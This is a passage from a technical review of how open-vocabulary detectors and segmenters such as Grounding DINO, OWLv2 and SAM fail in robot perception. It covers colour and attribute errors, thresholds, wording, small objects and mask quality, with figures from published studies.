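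Jiang and colleagues attribute the error to the text encoder, where a specific noun weakens the effect of the adjective. They found that changing only the attribute moved the text vector by an average cosine distance of 0.23 with vague nouns such as "object", but only 0.13 with specific ones such as "dog". Their method, DSAA, strengthens the attribute words inside the text encoder. It raised Grounding DINO's average over the eight FG-OVD sets from 33.5 to 54.0, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it only to 34.0.

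How Grounding DINO combines its scores could also explain the green dog. It scores each region against single words or pieces of words, then takes the average or maximum over the phrase. If the black dog scored 0.9 for "dog", 0.8 for "black", 0.3 for "object" and 0.1 for "green", then "green dog" would average 0.5, "green object" 0.2 and "black object" 0.55. A threshold of 0.4 would reproduce all the experiment's results, even if the text encoder kept the colours perfectly distinct.

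*SL-Ground* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this second explanation on car models, whose names often share words. "BMW X3 SUV" and "BMW X5 SUV" share two of their three words, and for any car, those two words score the same in both names. Li and colleagues built two versions of Grounding DINO with the same CLIP text encoder. One scored each word separately, and the other, SL-Ground, turned each full name into a single vector. After training on 189 car models, the word-by-word version reached an AP of 14.5. SL-Ground reached 70.6 with a similar number of candidate names per training image, and 86.0 when it trained with all the names at once.

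The comparison is imperfect because the word-by-word version also had to split the 189 names over several passes during testing. Scoring word by word is also only part of the problem, since OWL-ViT uses one vector per phrase and still scores only 26.5 on the hard set. SL-Ground averages 18.0 on FG-OVD before fine-tuning and 61.6 afterwards, so it needs training on fine distinctions to benefit from its design.

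Before that training, neither version could name car models, and both had an AP below 1. But the training also lowered SL-Ground's AP on the everyday objects in COCO from 48.8 to 30.5. Fine-tuning makes sense for a robot that sorts cars or shop products all day, but a household robot would lose more than it gained. Some categories also differ only in small details. *GUIDED* (2026) describes a dataset of 598 car models in which the shape of the headlamps separates a Ford Focus from a Ford Fiesta.

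In the 2026 results, these errors persist in modified versions of older detectors, but training reduces them a good deal. SAM 3, which has a newer design, still has trouble with phrases that have one wrong word, such as "red rose" for a pink rose.

### Surroundings, written words and negation

Contrastive training doesn't specify which part of an image should support a name. If most photographs of sitting people include a chair, an encoder may rely on the chair as evidence for "sitting". In the posture study, Tang and Jacob made heat maps of the areas that most affected the score. When the prompts described the position of the limbs, the heat maps concentrated more on the limbs and less on background textures and nearby objects.

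With the prompts about limbs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 71% to 63% and MetaCLIP 2's from 69% to 57%. The surroundings may have been helping the models. The evidence for this is weak, since heat maps are hard to interpret and the wording changed at the same time. Relying on the surroundings works well in typical scenes but fails in unusual ones, such as a tomato in a bowl of apples.

*Auto-Comp* compared objects on a white background with objects in a full scene. The scene almost always made CLIP and SigLIP models worse at matching colours to objects, although it improved their scores on other tests by up to 17.4 points. This shows that clutter interferes with naming in recent encoders, but not that the encoders mistake the background for the object. Surroundings may also explain why a detector matched the crane to the query "truck", but Najibi and colleagues didn't test this.

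Written words can mislead CLIP more directly. In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Captions on the web often repeat the words on signs, covers and packaging, so learning to recognize written words helps an encoder match images to captions during training. This often helps a robot, because the label on a tin is the best evidence of what is inside, but it becomes a problem when someone stores tomatoes in a crate marked "apples". The researchers tested the original CLIP on whole images, so their result doesn't show how often current encoders or detectors make the same mistake.

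Negation causes errors for a different reason. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) lists it among the basic functions of language that remain unreliable in CLIP-type models. The difficulty is partly geometric, because a vector for "no tomato" would have to be close to the vector of every picture without a tomato, whether it shows a beach, a train or an empty kitchen, and those vectors point in many different directions. Delisle and Perona cite a theoretical argument that, under assumptions modelled on CLIP, a single embedding space cannot represent content, attributes, spatial relations and negation all at once.

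Detectors can also mishandle negation. If a user asks for "a mug without a handle", a detector that scores words separately will find good matches for "mug" and "handle" on an ordinary mug, and "without" may barely lower the total score. *What "Not" to Detect* also attributes the error to the assumption that the described object exists. The planner can avoid the negated phrase by prompting for "mug" and "mug handle" separately, then choosing a mug whose box contains no handle. This works only if the detector finds the handles, because an ordinary mug would look like the right one if its handle were missed.

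## Why visible objects are missed

A detector can miss a visible object, such as a mug's handle, in three ways. It may propose no region around the object, score the region below the confidence threshold, or propose a good region that a later filter deletes. Lowering the threshold helps only with the second kind of miss, so a developer needs to know which kind is most common.

### Most objects get a region

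In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured whether detectors propose a region for an object at all. They took the 300 regions that OWLv2 ranked highest in each COCO image, ignored the labels, and counted an object as covered if at least one region overlapped it with an IoU of 0.5 or more. The regions covered 98.0% of objects of at least 1,024 square pixels (32 by 32) and 93.0% of objects of all sizes. Three detectors with other designs covered between 92% and 98% of the larger objects.

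*Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?* (2026) reports a similar result for phrases that each describe one object in a picture. With 300 regions per picture, at least 99.8% of the described objects had a matching region. Most of the remaining errors were in how the regions were ranked, and the right region was usually among the top five.

Allowing three hundred regions is generous, because the planner receives only the few that score above the threshold. Still, both results suggest that detectors usually miss reasonably sized objects because they score them too low.

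Fine-tuning can make this much worse. Bui and colleagues fine-tuned OWLv2 on a small set of images with 22 categories, then tested it on COCO objects outside those categories. Its regions still covered 78% of the larger ones, down from 98%, but its AP on them fell from 55.6 to 7.2 out of 100. The detector still put boxes around most of these objects but could no longer name them. A test on the 22 categories can't reveal this because it contains none of the affected objects. Blending a quarter of the original model back into fine-tuned detectors recovered some coverage in every combination Bui and colleagues tried, and lowered accuracy on the new categories by at most 2.47 points.

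Later filters mostly affect crowded scenes. Non-maximum suppression can't distinguish a duplicate box from the box of a neighbouring object. If two equal mugs stand one behind the other and their boxes are offset by less than a third of a mug's width, the boxes have an IoU above 0.5. A filter with that limit deletes one of the boxes, so one mug is missed.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a table has five mugs on it, and the detector's boxes for them score 0.62, 0.41, 0.33, 0.27 and 0.18. It also draws three "mug" boxes on other things, with scores of 0.44, 0.30 and 0.21. The threshold decides which of these eight boxes reach the planner:

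| Threshold | Mugs found | Mugs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

No threshold finds all the mugs without a false alarm, because one false box scores higher than four of the mugs. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.40 removes one false box and two mugs, so precision stays at two thirds. A threshold of 0.32 would be better than 0.40, since it finds three mugs with the same number of false alarms, one. But developers have to choose the threshold using other images, before they see these scores.

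The best choice depends on what each mistake costs. If a miss costs $m$ and a false alarm costs $f$, the total is

$$C = m \times \text{misses} + f \times \text{false alarms}$$

In this example, 0.15 is the best threshold when a false alarm does less harm than a miss, and 0.50 is the best when a false alarm does more than twice as much harm as a miss. A robot that can drive up to a possible mug and look again should use a low threshold, because a false alarm does little harm. A robot that grasps whatever the detector reports should use a higher one.

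### The same object under another name

A detection threshold that works for one word may not work for its synonym. Thakur and Singhal show a photograph in which OWL-ViT draws the same box around a person at a food truck for the prompts "person" and "human", but scores it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a threshold of 0.10, the detector therefore misses the person when the prompt is "human".

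One study tested four detectors with several wordings for each class, prompting only for objects that were in the image. The AP gap between the best and worst wording for a class averaged about 5 points for OWLv2 on both COCO and LVIS, but 23 points on COCO and 30 on LVIS for Grounding DINO. When two wordings both found an object, their boxes had an average IoU of at least 0.90 with every detector, so a change of wording usually changes the detector's score for an object but barely moves the box.

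The best wording also differs between detectors. These are AP figures out of 100 on the LVIS images, and the last column combines the results of four wordings:

| Detector | Standard name | "A photo of a ..." | Plural | Four wordings combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 62.3 | 35.5 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| OWL-ViT | 39.5 | 43.9 | 33.0 | 43.3 |
| OWLv2 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 70.1 | 69.2 |
| YOLO-World | 53.4 | 48.9 | 48.8 | 50.1 |

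Putting "a photo of a" before an object's name, as is common with CLIP, helps OWL-ViT but nearly halves Grounding DINO's average precision (AP). Grounding DINO scores image regions against single words, so "photo" may add noise.

To combine wordings, Thakur and Singhal run the detector once for each and group the boxes that overlap. Each group gets the score

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{mean confidence}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of wordings that produced the box})$$

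With "person" and "human" as the two wordings, the box at the food truck scores half of 0.143 plus half of 1, or 0.57. A false box that scored 0.40 for only one of the two words would get 0.45, so it would now rank below the food truck box, which had a lower original score but was found with both words. The new scores are on a different scale, so the developer has to choose a new threshold.

Thakur and Singhal report that combining wordings raises Grounding DINO's AP on LVIS by 5 points over the average single wording, but in their table the standard name alone scores higher still. On both LVIS and COCO, the combination beats the standard name only for OWL-ViT. Combining several synonyms is useful when nobody knows which word the detector handles best, but four wordings take four runs of the detector. If a developer can test the wordings in advance, picking a good one takes less compute and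 is usually more accurate.

Specialist vocabulary causes larger losses. *Vision–Language Models in Construction* (Madaschi, Taherian and colleagues, 2026) tested Grounding DINO on 144 images of 48 kinds of building-site objects. Each kind appears in three images, once plainly, once small and once partly hidden. The confidence threshold was 0.25, and a box needed an IoU of only 0.25 to count as correct.

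| Wording | Example | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday name | construction barrier | 0.448 | 0.752 |
| Synonym | barricade | 0.451 | 0.720 |
| Technical term | impact barrier | 0.395 | 0.622 |
| Plural of the technical term | impact barriers | 0.347 | 0.657 |
| Definition | a sentence about a device that absorbs a vehicle's impact | 0.230 | 0.496 |

Using a synonym lowers recall by only 3 points, but using a definition from a technical standard lowers it by 26. With the plural, the detector finds slightly more objects than with the singular technical term, but it also produces more false boxes. Some apparent misses may be correct, though. An impact barrier absorbs the force of a crash, and many barriers on a building site don't, so a detector that leaves them out is arguably applying the term correctly.

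Madaschi and colleagues also named several objects in one prompt. Overall recall fell slightly, from 0.752 to 0.716, rising indoors from 0.706 to 0.750 but falling outdoors from 0.800 to 0.680. They suggest that the mixed materials and temporary structures outdoors make the names interfere with one another. In an early-fusion detector, extra names do take attention away from faint objects, but this should also lower recall indoors. With three images per object, the indoor rise may be due to chance. The outdoor drop is a reason to be cautious about adding names to a prompt to suppress false boxes, because the extra names may also suppress correct detections.

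### Small objects

Detectors usually resize an image before processing it. If a detector reduces a frame from 3,840 to 768 pixels wide, a tomato on a worktop that was 40 pixels across shrinks to 8 pixels. The OWL-ViT version that Thakur and Singhal tested divides its input into patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The tomato would fill at most a sixteenth of one patch, and the patch's features would mostly reflect the worktop around it.

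A developer can preserve more detail by using a larger input, or by cutting the image into overlapping tiles and running the detector on each one. *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?* (Becker, Bayer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on aerial photographs. It uses detectors with fixed categories, but the loss of detail affects open-vocabulary detectors in the same way.

On drone pictures about 1,360 pixels long, raising the input size from 1,280 to 2,048 pixels added 3.8 to 5.3 points of average precision (AP) for the seven detectors trained at both sizes. Adding tiles while keeping the 1,280-pixel input gave a smaller gain, with scores 2.8 to 3.5 points below those from the larger input. Much of the benefit people attribute to tiling therefore comes from showing objects at a larger size. A larger input was also a better use of computing power than a larger model.

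Tiling did better on satellite and aerial images several thousand pixels wide, where training at full resolution ran out of memory. With an improved way of merging the results from each tile, it beat a single pass at 2,048 pixels by 4.3 to 5.6 points.

Merging is difficult because an object on the seam between two tiles can produce both a full box and a fragment. In one illustration, the two have an IoU of 0.41, which is too low for non-maximum suppression to delete the fragment, so one object becomes two. The method that Becker and colleagues propose gives less weight to predictions near the edge of a tile. At a distance $d$ from the edge, with an overlap of width $\Delta$, the weight is

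$$w(d) = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\min\!\left(\frac{d}{\Delta},\,1\right)\right)$$

A prediction a quarter of the way into the overlap gets a weight of 0.15 from one tile and 0.85 from its neighbour. The two weights always add up to one, so objects in the overlap aren't counted twice.

The merging step can lose objects. With an early setting, it treated close neighbours in the drone pictures as one object. This lowered recall by 20 to 25 points among objects that overlapped another of the same class, even in a single pass without tiles. A finer setting recovered most of the loss.

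Tiling also gives an open-vocabulary detector more chances to hallucinate an object. If a frame is split into 12 tiles and only one contains the tomato, the detector could falsely report a tomato in any of the other 11. At a false positive rate of 0.05 per tile without a tomato, that is roughly one false box every two frames. But most people who use such a detector can't retrain it for larger images, so tiling may be the only practical option.

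### Blind spots in street scenes

Detectors miss some objects that are large enough to detect. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in these misses. They started with 179 photographs from LostAndFound, a set of street scenes with toys, animals and other hazards on the road. Each photograph had one annotated object of at least 3,000 pixels. They used an image generator to replace that object with strange ones, using prompts made from up to four random dictionary words. They removed failed images by hand, which left 3,539.

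They tested four open-vocabulary detectors with five vague prompts, and compared them with Faster R-CNN, an older detector trained on COCO's fixed categories. These are some results on the real photographs, at a threshold of 0.1:

| Detector and prompt | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 154 | 25 | 1,888 |
| Grounding DINO, "something on the street" | 100 | 79 | 2,400 |
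| OmDet-Turbo, "object" | 152 | 27 | 368 |
| YOLO-World, "object" | 22 | 157 | 0 |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 133 | 46 | 197 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37 | 142 | 680 |

Grounding DINO found four times as many real objects as Faster R-CNN, which had no category for most of them. The difference was smaller on the generated objects, where Grounding DINO found 84% with the prompt "object" and Faster R-CNN found 62%. The false alarm count is inflated because the annotations cover only one object per picture, so detecting a parked car counts as a false alarm even though a car is also an "object".

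The misses were concentrated in certain scenes. Mütze and colleagues generated four sets with slightly different settings and ranked the scenes in each by the number of misses. The rankings correlated with one another at 0.90 to 0.96, although the objects were different each time. Correlations with the results for real objects were lower, at 0.44 to 0.61.

Every object in a scene had been in the same place, so the researchers next varied the position. They made 2,000 copies of each of several scenes and painted one object, about 100 by 130 pixels, at a random position on the road in each copy. Grounding DINO's misses were clustered in particular areas. In one scene, it had great difficulty detecting objects in the lower right corner, while in parts of other scenes it missed nothing. The clusters remained when every object was a robot. Their locations varied with the scene, prompt and detector,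 so a developer can't assume that the same part of the image will always be unreliable.

Mütze and colleagues conclude that an object's location matters more than what the object is. Their experiment supports this for prompts such as "object on the street", which don't require the detector to recognise a particular kind of object, but it is much weaker evidence about searches for something specific, such as a tomato. The apparent effect of location may also be due to something else, such as how strongly an object contrasts with the road beneath it. In a side test, they pasted plain ovals over the real objects, and Grounding DINO detected 175 of 179 white ones and 162 of 179 grey ones. It found only 1 of 16 patches of copied road. An object that blends into a shadow or dark asphalt would be similarly hard to find. The generator could also have contributed, because a place where it often fails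 to paint an object would look like a blind spot on the map.

### Unusual appearance and disputed words

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, found other familiar objects that OWLv2 misses. They were looking for images in which a multimodal language model claims to see an absent object. To confirm the absence automatically, they kept an image only if OWLv2's best box for the object scored no more than 0.1. They then checked this step by hand on ten random images for each of 380 objects.

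The object was visible in 5.2% of the images, and another 7.8% were unclear. OWLv2 missed pots and faucets in plain view, as well as very small mountain bikes. For "mouse" it missed cartoon and plush mice, and for "egg" it missed coloured eggs. Most of the errors came from a few categories, so they were systematic. The threshold was already as low as 0.1, so lowering it slightly may not recover many of these objects.

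Augustin and colleagues calculated the 5.2% only from images in which OWLv2 did not detect the object and the language model answered "yes". It is therefore not OWLv2's miss rate, which would also have to include the images in which OWLv2 detected the object.

Some of these failures depend on what a word is taken to cover. Augustin and colleagues count OWLv2 as failing when it did not report trucks and vans for the prompt "car", but test sets differ on what "car" includes, and "mouse" is just as ambiguous. A blue egg is an egg by any ordinary standard, so missing one is a real failure. People also disagree about which phrases mean the same thing. When two raters judged the wordings that Thakur and Singhal had classed as equivalent, they agreed on the scope of 70.6% of them, about the rate expected by chance given how often each rater chose each answer.

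A developer can often tell a mismatch in wording from a real miss by trying a narrower word. If "van" produces a confident box where "car" produced none, the detector can find the vehicle but applies "car" more narrowly than the user does. The developer can then prompt for "car", "van" and "truck" and accept a box for any of them. If no reasonable word produces a box, the detector has missed the object.

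Switching to a broader word such as "vehicle" is less reliable. In Thakur and Singhal's COCO test, broad words lowered OWLv2's AP from 79 to 30 and Grounding DINO's from 75 to 56. Much of this drop comes from the scoring, which counted a "vehicle" box on a bus as wrong when the target was a bicycle. But a robot looking for a bicycle would also have to rule out the buses.

When a text prompt misses an object, an example image may help. Some detectors accept a picture of the target instead of text and search for regions with similar features. This suits a particular object with an unusual appearance, such as a child's plush mouse, because the user doesn't have to find the word that the detector associates with it. But the user has to supply the picture, which shows only one colour and one angle. A photograph of a red mug could lead the detector to miss a blue one that the word "mug" would have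 found.

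## How segmentation masks go wrong

A robot that passes a detector's box to a segmenter such as Segment Anything (SAM) can get a bad mask because the box is wrong or because the segmenter draws a bad outline inside a good box.

### From box to mask

SAM processes the picture once with a large image encoder, then handles the prompt with two much smaller parts. The prompt encoder turns the corners of the box into vectors, and the mask decoder combines these with the image features to decide which pixels belong to the object. According to *SAM-based instance segmentation models for the automation of structural damage detection* (2024), the two small parts take about 50 milliseconds in total on an ordinary processor. A robot can therefore outline the objects in several boxes in one picture without rerunning the slow image encoder.

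SAM receives the coordinates of the detector's box but not the label. When Grounding DINO draws a "tractor" box around the golden retriever, SAM outlines the dog accurately, and the robot's software labels that outline "tractor". According to the survey *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025), missed objects and inaccurate boxes also cause errors in the mask. A person checking the output may find the wrong label harder to spot on a mask, because an outline that follows the dog's fur looks more careful than a box.

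Better boxes remove only some of the errors. *RSPrompter* (2023) compared a detector's boxes with annotated ones as prompts for SAM on satellite and aerial images. The annotated boxes raised mask AP only from 51.5 to 52.6 out of 100. At the lenient threshold of 0.5 IoU, AP rose from 74.8 to 84.6. More masks were therefore roughly in the right place, but many outlines were still poor. These images look very different from everyday photographs, so a household robot would probably lose less accuracy when SAM turns boxes into masks.

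### Parts, merged objects and neat masks of the wrong thing

A mask can fail in several ways, and each affects a robot differently:

| Error | Example for the prompt "mug" | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor outline | The mask spills onto the table or cuts off the rim | Reach slightly to one side, or too far |
| Part taken for whole | The mask covers only the handle | Open the gripper too little |
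| Merged objects | One mask covers the mug and the bowl next to it | Plan a grip for one large object |
| Good outline of the wrong object | A neat mask of the bowl, labelled "mug" | Bring the bowl |

Segmentation models often mistake a part for the whole because the prompt is ambiguous. A click on a mug's handle could mean the handle or the mug, so SAM can return three masks for one click: the whole, a part and a smaller part. A box is clearer but doesn't always prevent mistakes. *FMG-Det* (2025), which uses SAM to correct badly drawn boxes in training data, reports that most masks are good but some cover only part of the object or include some background. Jointed objects seem especially difficult. *RobotSeg* (2025) gives examples of SAM 2.1 leaving out parts of a robot and including things around it after a user drew a box on the first frame of a video, but it gives no error rate.

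A mask is more likely to merge objects when the box is too big. *SAMRefiner* (2025) found that an oversized box can lead SAM to include other objects or background. The clearest figures come from *PicoSAM3* (Bonazzi, Farronato and colleagues, 2026), which describes a much smaller model designed to run inside a camera's sensor. Software crops the picture to the detector's box plus a margin of 10% on each side, then shrinks the crop to 96 by 96 pixels. The model outlines the main object near the centre. On COCO, its masks had a mean IoU of 0.71 when no other object was centred inside the crop, 0.64 with one or two others and 0.57 with three or more. Full-sized segmenters work from a sharper picture, so crowding probably reduces their accuracy less.

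PicoSAM3 is also sensitive to the size of the crop margin, because all its training crops had a margin of 10%. Its mean IoU fell from 65% to 57% with no margin and to 56% with a 20% margin. A developer who replaces the detector in such a system should check whether the new one draws tighter or looser boxes.

*FMG-Det* includes a simple check that a robot could use. It draws a new box around SAM's mask and ignores the mask if the new box differs too much from the original. This would catch a mask that covers only the mug's handle, because the new box would be far too small. It would miss the wrong label on the dog called "tractor", because the dog's mask fits its box closely.

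### A good IoU and the wrong distance

Suppose a cup covers 400 pixels and is 0.60 m from the camera. The mask covers all 400, plus 100 pixels of the background, which is 1.60 m away. The overlap is 400 pixels and the combined area is 500, so the IoU is 0.80, well above the usual pass mark. If the robot finds the cup's distance by averaging the depth readings inside the mask, it gets

$$\frac{400 \times 0.60 + 100 \times 1.60}{500} = 0.80 \text{ m}$$

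The gripper would aim for a point 20 cm behind the cup and probably knock it over. The median reading is still 0.60 m, because more than half of the pixels are on the cup.

When a mask covers the whole object and some background, the error in its mean depth is $(1-\text{IoU})$ times the depth gap between the object and the background. Even at a high IoU of 0.95, the mean depth for a cup is 15 cm too large if the wall is 3 m behind it.

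The median corrects the distance but not the sideways position. If the cup is 20 pixels square and the extra pixels form a strip 5 pixels wide along its right side, the centre of the mask is 2.5 pixels too far to the right, which is 1 cm for a cup 8 cm wide.

A mask that misses 80 of the cup's 400 pixels and adds none also has an IoU of 0.80. Its mean depth is correct, but if the missing pixels are the handle, a robot that has to hold the cup by its handle won't find one. A developer therefore can't judge from IoU alone whether a segmenter is good enough for grasping. A more useful test would measure the errors in distance, position and width that the segmenter's masks cause.

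### How much the box changes the mask

Most tests of segmenters use a box that software calculates from the correct mask to fit the object exactly. In *BREPS*, Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) tested segmenters with boxes that people drew. They showed 500 images to 2,500 people, half on computers and half on phones. Each person saw an image for three seconds, then the target object alone for another three, and then drew a box around it from memory. This produced 50 boxes for every object.

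The table gives mask IoU out of 100. In the columns for people's boxes, the number after ± is the standard deviation across the 50 people, averaged over the images. SAM-HQ and SAM-HQ 2 are versions of SAM and SAM 2 designed for finer outlines. ADE20K is a set of indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Model (largest version) | COCO, people's boxes | ADE20K, people's boxes | COCO, exact box | COCO, worst plausible box |
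|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 85.1 ± 12.6 | 63.7 ± 13.0 | 87.5 | 74.7 |
| SAM-HQ | 86.9 ± 10.3 | 68.7 ± 13.8 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| SAM 2.1 | 85.5 ± 13.1 | 65.4 ± 15.6 | 87.8 | 59.8 |
| SAM-HQ 2 | 86.6 ± 13.3 | 69.7 ± 17.2 | 89.5 | 66.6 |

On COCO, average IoU is only one to three points lower with people's boxes than with exact boxes, though the comparison is approximate because the last two columns cover more images. The spread in scores is the bigger problem. IoU can't exceed 100, so a standard deviation of 13 around an average of 85 suggests that most boxes gave good masks and a few gave very bad ones. Scores for the newer SAM 2.1 vary at least as much as those for the original. A small spread isn't enough by itself, since RobustSAM, a version of SAM for degraded images, had a standard deviation of only 5.9 on COCO but an average of 61.5.

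A better-fitting box doesn't reliably produce a better mask. The rank correlation between box fit and mask quality averaged 0.4 or less on most of the ten datasets. To see why, Moskalenko and colleagues took a few objects and tried every height and width of box centred on each one, about a million runs per object. Mask quality was high over large ranges of box sizes but dropped suddenly at certain points, and a change of one pixel sometimes spoiled the mask.

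For the last column, they searched for the worst box that a person might still plausibly draw. They started with the exact box and moved its edges in 50 small steps, using the model's gradients to find the changes that harmed the mask most. A penalty kept the box about as accurate as people's boxes usually are. This lowered IoU by about 30 points on average across all the datasets. A detector's boxes aren't chosen to harm the mask, so losses this large should occur only occasionally on a robot.

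People also make different mistakes from detectors. Phone users, for example, drew less accurate boxes than computer users, perhaps because their fingers got in the way, which isn't a problem for a detector. When Bonazzi and colleagues added random errors of about 5% to the position and size of the box, PicoSAM3's mean IoU on COCO fell by less than one point, from 0.653 to 0.644. Both findings can be true, because a few very bad masks barely change an average. In a robot, the detector's box shifts slightly from frame to frame, so a mask could fail in one frame and recover in the next. Running the segmenter on several slightly shifted boxes and keeping the pixels that most of the masks share would probably help, and it adds little computation because the image encoder runs only once.

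### Asking for an object that has been replaced

In *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models return an empty mask when a similar object has replaced the requested one. Their benchmark, HalluSegBench, has 3,673 pairs of images covering 816 kinds of object. Each pair consists of a photograph and a copy in which an image generator replaced one object, such as a blue bus with a yellow taxi, and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

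Both tests ask the model to segment an object that isn't in the picture. In the swapped-word test, the model gets the original photograph of the bus and a request for the taxi. In the swapped-object test, it gets the edited picture of the taxi and a request for the bus. The correct answer in both tests is an empty mask.

All the models in the test are multimodal language models that can also produce masks. Each replaces both the detector and the segmenter, so the results don't show how often Grounding DINO and SAM make this mistake when used together.

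One of the two metrics, ΔIoU, measures how much the overlap drops when the requested object is absent:

$$\Delta\text{IoU} = \text{IoU}_{\text{present}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{absent}}$$

The first term compares the mask for "bus" with the real bus in the original photograph. The second compares the mask for the absent object with the object in its place. Higher ΔIoU is better, but the metric also rewards accurate outlines. A model that outlines the bus with an IoU of 0.90 and then puts a "bus" mask on the taxi that replaced it, with an IoU of 0.40, scores 0.50. A model that outlines the bus with an IoU of 0.40 and correctly returns nothing for the taxi scores 0.40.

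The other metric, the confusion mask score (CMS), looks only at false masks:

$$\text{CMS} = \frac{\alpha\,|C| + |N|}{\alpha\,|M|}$$

Here $M$ is the true mask of the similar object, $C$ is the part of the false mask that lies on it, and $N$ is the rest of the false mask. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, so a false pixel on the similar object counts three times as much as one elsewhere. An empty mask scores 0, a perfect outline of the taxi scores 1, and a mask of the same size on the empty road scores 0.33. These are the results for requests that describe an object directly:

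| Model | CMS, swapped word | CMS, swapped object | ΔIoU, swapped word | ΔIoU, swapped object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-7B | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| LISA-13B | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| PixelLM-13B | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| GLaMM-7B | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Seg-Zero | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| VisionReasoner | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| SESAME-7B | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
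| RobustSeg | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Every model still segments removed objects. LISA-7B scores 0.73, which a model would also get by outlining the replacement perfectly in 73% of the pictures and returning nothing in the rest. The larger LISA does slightly better. Seg-Zero and VisionReasoner, which write out their reasoning before answering, do worse than SESAME, which was trained to reject requests for absent objects.

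Every model except VisionReasoner does worse on CMS when the object changes than when the word does. Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the surroundings, since a street scene may still suggest a bus after the bus has gone. This is plausible, but the edited pictures could also contribute, because a generator that paints a taxi into the space left by a bus may make the taxi look a little like a bus. The true masks for the edited pictures also come from Grounded SAM, which is itself a detector chained to a segmenter, although people checked the results and removed bad examples.

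The proposed remedy, RobustSeg, is trained on all four combinations of image and request in each pair. It learns to outline the requested object if the image contains it, and otherwise to return an empty mask and answer that there is no such object. The abstract reports 30% less hallucination, which matches the average improvement in CMS over SESAME across four tests (the two above, and the same two with requests that need some reasoning). The improvement was 46% and 49% for swapped words but only 6% and 18% for swapped objects.

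Even the 6% is doubtful. When Li and colleagues split the swapped-object results by object size, RobustSeg beats SESAME only on small objects, by 0.01, and loses on medium and large ones. This is inconsistent with its overall lead of 0.03. Unlike SESAME, RobustSeg was also trained on other pairs from the same benchmark. I would therefore trust the improvement on swapped words but not on removed objects.

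SAM 3 may have a similar weakness despite its presence score. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* cites a test with edited images in which SAM 3 and other models often returned accurate masks for misleading prompts.

### Glass and mirrors

A drinking glass mostly shows whatever is behind it, so a segmenter has little besides edges and reflections to detect it by. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Segment Anything Model (SAM) Meets Glass* that the first SAM often failed to detect transparent objects and mirrors. Later results suggest that finding the glass is harder than outlining it.

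*Inspiring the Next Generation of Segment Anything Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested SAM and SAM 2 on Trans10K, a set of about 10,000 images of transparent objects. It measured the balanced error rate, which is the average of the percentage of object pixels that a mask misses and the percentage of background pixels that it wrongly includes. Without a prompt, the rate was 14.1% for SAM and 23.1% for SAM 2. With a box around the true object, it fell to 7.9% and 6.9%. The best specialist model had a rate of 10.4%, but it had to find the glass without a box. The results without a prompt also make SAM and SAM 2 look better than they are, because Zhao and colleagues used the correct mask to choose which of the models' many segments to keep.

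SAM 3 can find glass from a text prompt, but the result depends heavily on the wording. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* reports that on Trans10K, the model returned a detection in 93% of images when prompted with "glass" and in 1% when prompted with "see-through object". Before applying the presence score, SAM 3 computes a map of which pixels fit the phrase, and this map had an IoU of 0.88 for "glass" and 0.84 for "see-through object". As with camouflaged objects, the network had located the glass but the presence score suppressed the detection, so an ordinary noun is the safer prompt.

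Bottles and drinking glasses are also easier to segment than glass doors, so a robot that can find a wine glass may still drive into a glass door. *Glass Surface Detection* (2025) points out that transparent objects usually have visible edges, whereas large panes often do not.

Even a perfect mask may not give the robot the right distance, because depth sensors misread glass and mirrors. If most of the depth readings inside a drinking glass's mask come from the wall behind it, their median is wrong too.

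For robot grasping, *RepSAM* (Chu, 2026) reports a mean IoU of 34.7% for SAM and 40.3% for SAM 2 on ClearGrasp, a dataset of transparent objects. These were each model's lowest scores across six datasets. Transparency explains only part of SAM's low score, because SAM reached at most 51.3% on the other five datasets, far below its results with hand-drawn boxes. After full retraining on each dataset, SAM reached 88.5% on ClearGrasp and averaged 90.9% over all six, so training on similar images removes most of the disadvantage on transparent objects.

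### Thin and hidden objects

Small errors lower IoU more for thin objects. A mask that extends one pixel too far on every side of a mug measuring 100 by 100 pixels has an IoU of 0.96. The same error on both sides of a cable 4 pixels wide reduces the IoU to 0.67. Low mask resolution adds to the problem. SAM 3 resizes each image to 1,008 by 1,008 pixels but predicts masks on a grid of only 288 by 288 cells, so each cell is 3.5 pixels wide, nearly the width of that cable. I found no good measurements of how often current segmenters fail on cables, forks or similar household objects.

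There is slightly more evidence on mostly hidden objects. Bonazzi and colleagues report that PicoSAM3 becomes unreliable when less than about 30% of the object is visible. Of 500 failures that Chu examined, 40% involved mirror-like reflections and 35% involved objects more than 80% hidden. Another 15% involved unfamiliar shapes, and the rest had other causes, such as camera noise and blur. These are shares of the failures, so they don't show how often a segmenter fails on a hidden or shiny object.

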